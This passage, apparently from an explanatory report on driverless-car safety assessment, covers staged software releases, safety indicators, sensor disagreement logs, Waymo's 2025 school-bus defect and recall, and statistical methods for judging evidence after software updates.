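- **What did the two development teams share?** They may have used the same specification, the same training images or the same company to label them.
- **How many joint failures could the tests have detected?** Supporting a claim that both detectors miss only one pedestrian in a million takes about three million encounters without a joint miss, however well each detector has done in its own tests.
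- **What change would make the claim false?** A software update could move both detectors onto one neural network and end their independence without altering any of the hardware.

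## How is brittleness assessed in operation?

The evidence in a safety case covers one version of the software in the conditions its developers tested. After release, cities rebuild junctions, new kinds of vehicle appear, lenses get scratched, and the developers keep updating the software. A large fleet also encounters situations that the test cars did not. Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a one-in-100-million-mile situation about twice a year.

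### Staged release

A company can release a new version of its driving software in stages. At first the new version runs in the car without controlling it, and engineers study the moments when it would have acted differently from the old one. Then it drives a few cars, and finally the whole fleet.

A small trial reveals only frequent faults. In August 2025, Waymo released software that made some cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* to NHTSA (2025) lists 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the cars had tried the release for two weeks, they would have driven 200,000 miles and had an 85% chance of receiving no citations. A trial during the school holidays would not have revealed the fault. The trial would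 have needed about 3.6 million miles, or nearly two weeks of driving by the entire fleet, for a 95% chance of at least one citation.

### Indicators tied to the safety case

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit, chosen so that going over the limit casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case. UL 4600 expects developers to define these indicators. For the imaginary car, they might include:

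| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The camera channel misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | Pedestrians that only the lidar channel reports | 1 in 1,000 |
| The clock rarely loses synchronisation | Clock faults | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| The map matches the road | Real objects that the software discarded because of the map | 15 in a million |
| The emergency brake rarely has to act | Emergency stops | 1 in 10,000 hours |

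An indicator can show that a claim is false before anyone is hurt. If the clock fails ten times in 10,000 hours, the fault tree's figure for the clock is wrong, even if the car was on an empty road every time.

Waymo was tracking a similar indicator in 2025. Its engineers found the cause of the school-bus problem in October, while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. But an indicator only helps if somebody has thought to measure the right thing, and because indicators come from the list of hazards, they miss any hazard left off it.

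### Logs of disagreements and near misses

Disagreements between channels are easy evidence to collect, because the car can record them without knowing which channel is right. Suppose a car meets 500 pedestrians a day, and its camera and lidar each miss one in 1,000. The lidar then reports about 3.5 pedestrians a week that the camera misses. If the camera's lens deteriorates and it starts to miss five in 1,000, that number rises to about 17.5, while the number that only the camera reports stays about the same. Engineers still have to check some of the recordings, because the lidar might be reporting pedestrians who aren't there. They can also compare cars, since a rise in one car suggests a worn part, while a rise in every car after an update suggests a software fault.

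The log does not record pedestrians that both channels miss. The two fleets in this table therefore have identical logs, even though one misses 200 times as many pedestrians as the other.

| Per million pedestrians | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lidar channel reports the pedestrian | 999 | 999 |
| Only the camera channel reports the pedestrian | 999 | 999 |
| Neither does | 1 | 200 |

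Ecologists estimate how many animals two surveys both missed by multiplying the number found only by the first survey by the number found only by the second, then dividing by the number found by both. Applied to either fleet, this method gives about one missed pedestrian in a million, because it assumes that the surveys are independent. Finding the other 199 requires a source that does not share the channels' weakness, such as a bystander's complaint or a camera on someone else's vehicle.

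Near misses have the same limitation. They are far more common than crashes, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. But the car uses its own sensors and software to measure how close it came to someone, so it won't log a near miss with a cyclist it never detected.

### Adapting while driving

A car can also act on such evidence itself. Engineers describe self-adapting systems with a cycle of four steps, which share a store of knowledge about the system and its surroundings. In the imaginary car, the cycle might work like this:

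1. **Monitor.** The software counts how many of the lidar's pedestrians the camera confirms.
2. **Analyse.** The share has dropped from 99.9% to 90% in ten minutes, and only on the left, which suggests dirt on one lens and not fog.
3. **Plan.** The software chooses to wash the lens and to drive more slowly until the share recovers.
4. **Execute.** The car does both, and the cycle starts again.

*Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) reports on a seminar about machines that adapt in this way. Participants suggested borrowing measures from control theory, such as how long a system takes to settle after a disturbance and how far it overshoots. On these measures, a car that takes two seconds to slow down is more resilient than one that takes 20. Participants also hoped for "antifragile" systems, which get better at handling disturbances by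 experiencing them. The field had no agreed definitions or metrics, and participants concluded that much work remained before industry could adopt the idea.

Adaptation makes assessment harder because the running system, rather than its designers, must handle disturbances. Assessors have to judge both the system's behaviour and the rules by which it changes that behaviour. Misdiagnosing a fault can also cause damage, as when the Hakuto-R lander began rejecting readings from a working altitude sensor.

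### The school buses

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The fault came from the interaction between the new predictions and the older feature, so a test of the predictions alone could easily have missed it.

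American companies have to report certain crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, for example, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). This requirement does not cover a car that passes a school bus without crashing. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case of this on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. NHTSA (2025) told Waymo in a letter that it had opened its school-bus inquiry in October 2025 because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta. The regulator thought there had likely been others, given how far the fleet drove each week.

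Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars on 10 December. By then the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes, the latest on 1 December. In that case the bus's signals had been on for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses, and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a district official who said the company refused. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

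### The remote assistant's answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Meanwhile, four other vehicles passed the bus. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

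Here the human backup made matters worse, because the car had already stopped and would have been safe if it had waited. Suppose that cars stop for 10,000 buses with active signals and ask about 1,000 of them, and that the assistants answer 1% of those questions wrongly. That adds ten illegal passes. Asking does keep cars from sitting for hours behind parked buses whose signals are off. A safer rule would let a car move only when the assistant and the software both find no active signals, but it would cause more delay.

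A remote assistant may also share the software's weaknesses. If both depend on the same camera images, glare that hides a flashing light from one may hide it from the other. Measuring how often this happens would require records of the questions the software sends and the answers assistants give. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all refused to disclose it.

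### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into the remedy because most of the incidents had happened after it was introduced (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

The fix may still have helped, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The defect had been active for about eight weeks before the fix was complete, while almost a year had passed since, and the fleet had roughly doubled its weekly mileage. If half of the incidents had fallen in each period, the rate per mile would have dropped by about 90%, even allowing for the summer holidays. A large majority after the fix would mean a smaller drop, or none. Outsiders can't calculate the change because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents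 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The fix may have removed the cause that Waymo found while leaving others. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but Austin and Atlanta had reported about 25 incidents between them by the end of November. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the Atlanta cases from May onwards, and any that came before the August release must have had a different cause. On 12 January the car stopped, then drove on because of the assistant's answer. An engineer who checked only that the old feature no longer overrode the stop would have passed the fix, so a better test is whether cars still pass buses with the stop arm out, for whatever reason.

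To show with 95% confidence that citations had fallen to a tenth of their earlier rate, Waymo would have needed about 36 million miles of driving without a citation, or 18 weeks at the fleet's pace in late 2025. It filed the recall three weeks after completing the fix. Trials with a real bus on a closed road would have been faster, but they can cover only the situations testers arrange.

Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. If that account is complete, and if police and bus cameras were monitoring as closely as before, its vehicles have driven well over 36 million miles without a citation, which is good evidence of an improvement. However, the improvement came from later software, so it does not show that the November fix worked.

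In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman sees a pattern, because Waymo also took quick measures against floodwater and freeway construction zones, kept driving, and then had more incidents. It restricted freeway driving after six construction-zone events in April 2026, but seven more followed on 18 May. Koopman asks what has changed to make the next quick fix more believable. The comparison slightly overstates the software's failings, since two of the three measures began as limits on where cars could drive. However, all three failed because there was no check on whether the danger had gone.

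### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo has published far more crash data than its competitors, and the results are consistently good. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study of the first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police than human benchmarks predicted. A follow-up over 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

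Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

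The latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo (2026) compares its vehicles with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts every crash, regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
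|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 185 | About 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployed | About 78 | About 435 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact, so the true intervals are somewhat wider. Even so, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo produced the comparison itself, but the research has been peer reviewed and the company reports its crashes to federal authorities (Quartz, 2026).

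The figures are strong evidence that, on average, Waymo's cars have crashed less than human drivers on the kinds of road they serve. They are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the American average of one death per 92 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, too few for a useful comparison.

They also provide almost no information about rare conditions. Suppose some condition makes up one mile in 10,000, so that the fleet has driven about 27,000 miles in it. Human drivers at their usual rate would be expected to have 0.04 airbag crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times worse than people in that condition, the expected number would be 0.4, too few to detect among 78. The school-bus violations are a real example, because none of those linked to the recall caused a collision and so they did not affect the crash rate. When CBS News asked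 about NHTSA's inquiry, Waymo pointed to its rate of injury crashes. That rate is low, but it does not answer the question. The record would likewise not cover a new city with snow and ice.

### What an update does to old evidence

The 271 million miles were driven by many earlier versions of the software, and none by the next version. Most of the program stays the same after each update, so discarding the old record would be wasteful, but the August release showed that it is rash to assume the whole record still applies.

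Conservative Bayesian inference offers a way to put numbers on this. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London, developed it for assessors who have some confidence in a system before it runs but can't describe that confidence in full detail. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the design and the tests, that a car has a certain serious failure at most once in ten million miles. The assessor wants to be confident that it happens at most once in a million miles. The method fills in everything the assessor has not specified in the most pessimistic way:

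- In the 90% case, the car fails exactly once in ten million miles, the worst rate that fits the belief.
- In the other 10%, it fails just over once in a million miles. A car like that is too dangerous, but only slightly, so it has the best chance of getting through a long test without being found out.

Write θ for the 90%, ε for the lower rate, *p* for the higher one and *N* for the miles driven without a failure. The confidence that the car meets the limit is then at least

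θe^(−ε*N*) / (θe^(−ε*N*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pN*)).

After one million clean miles, this is 95.7%, and after three million it is 99.3%. An assessor who started at 50% would reach only 94% after three million. If the assessor's initial belief had concerned the same limit of one in a million, clean driving would not have raised their confidence, because in the worst case a car that misses the limit is barely worse than one that meets it.

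The company then updates the software, and the assessor sees a 5% chance that the update has pushed the failure rate over the limit. Confidence drops from 99.3% to 94.3%. Returning to 99.3% takes another 2.3 million miles without a failure, which Waymo's fleet would cover in four days. For a failure 100 times rarer, closer to the rate of fatal crashes, every distance in the example is 100 times longer, so recovery takes about 230 million miles. That is more than a year at four million miles a week, and the company will probably have updated the software again long before then.
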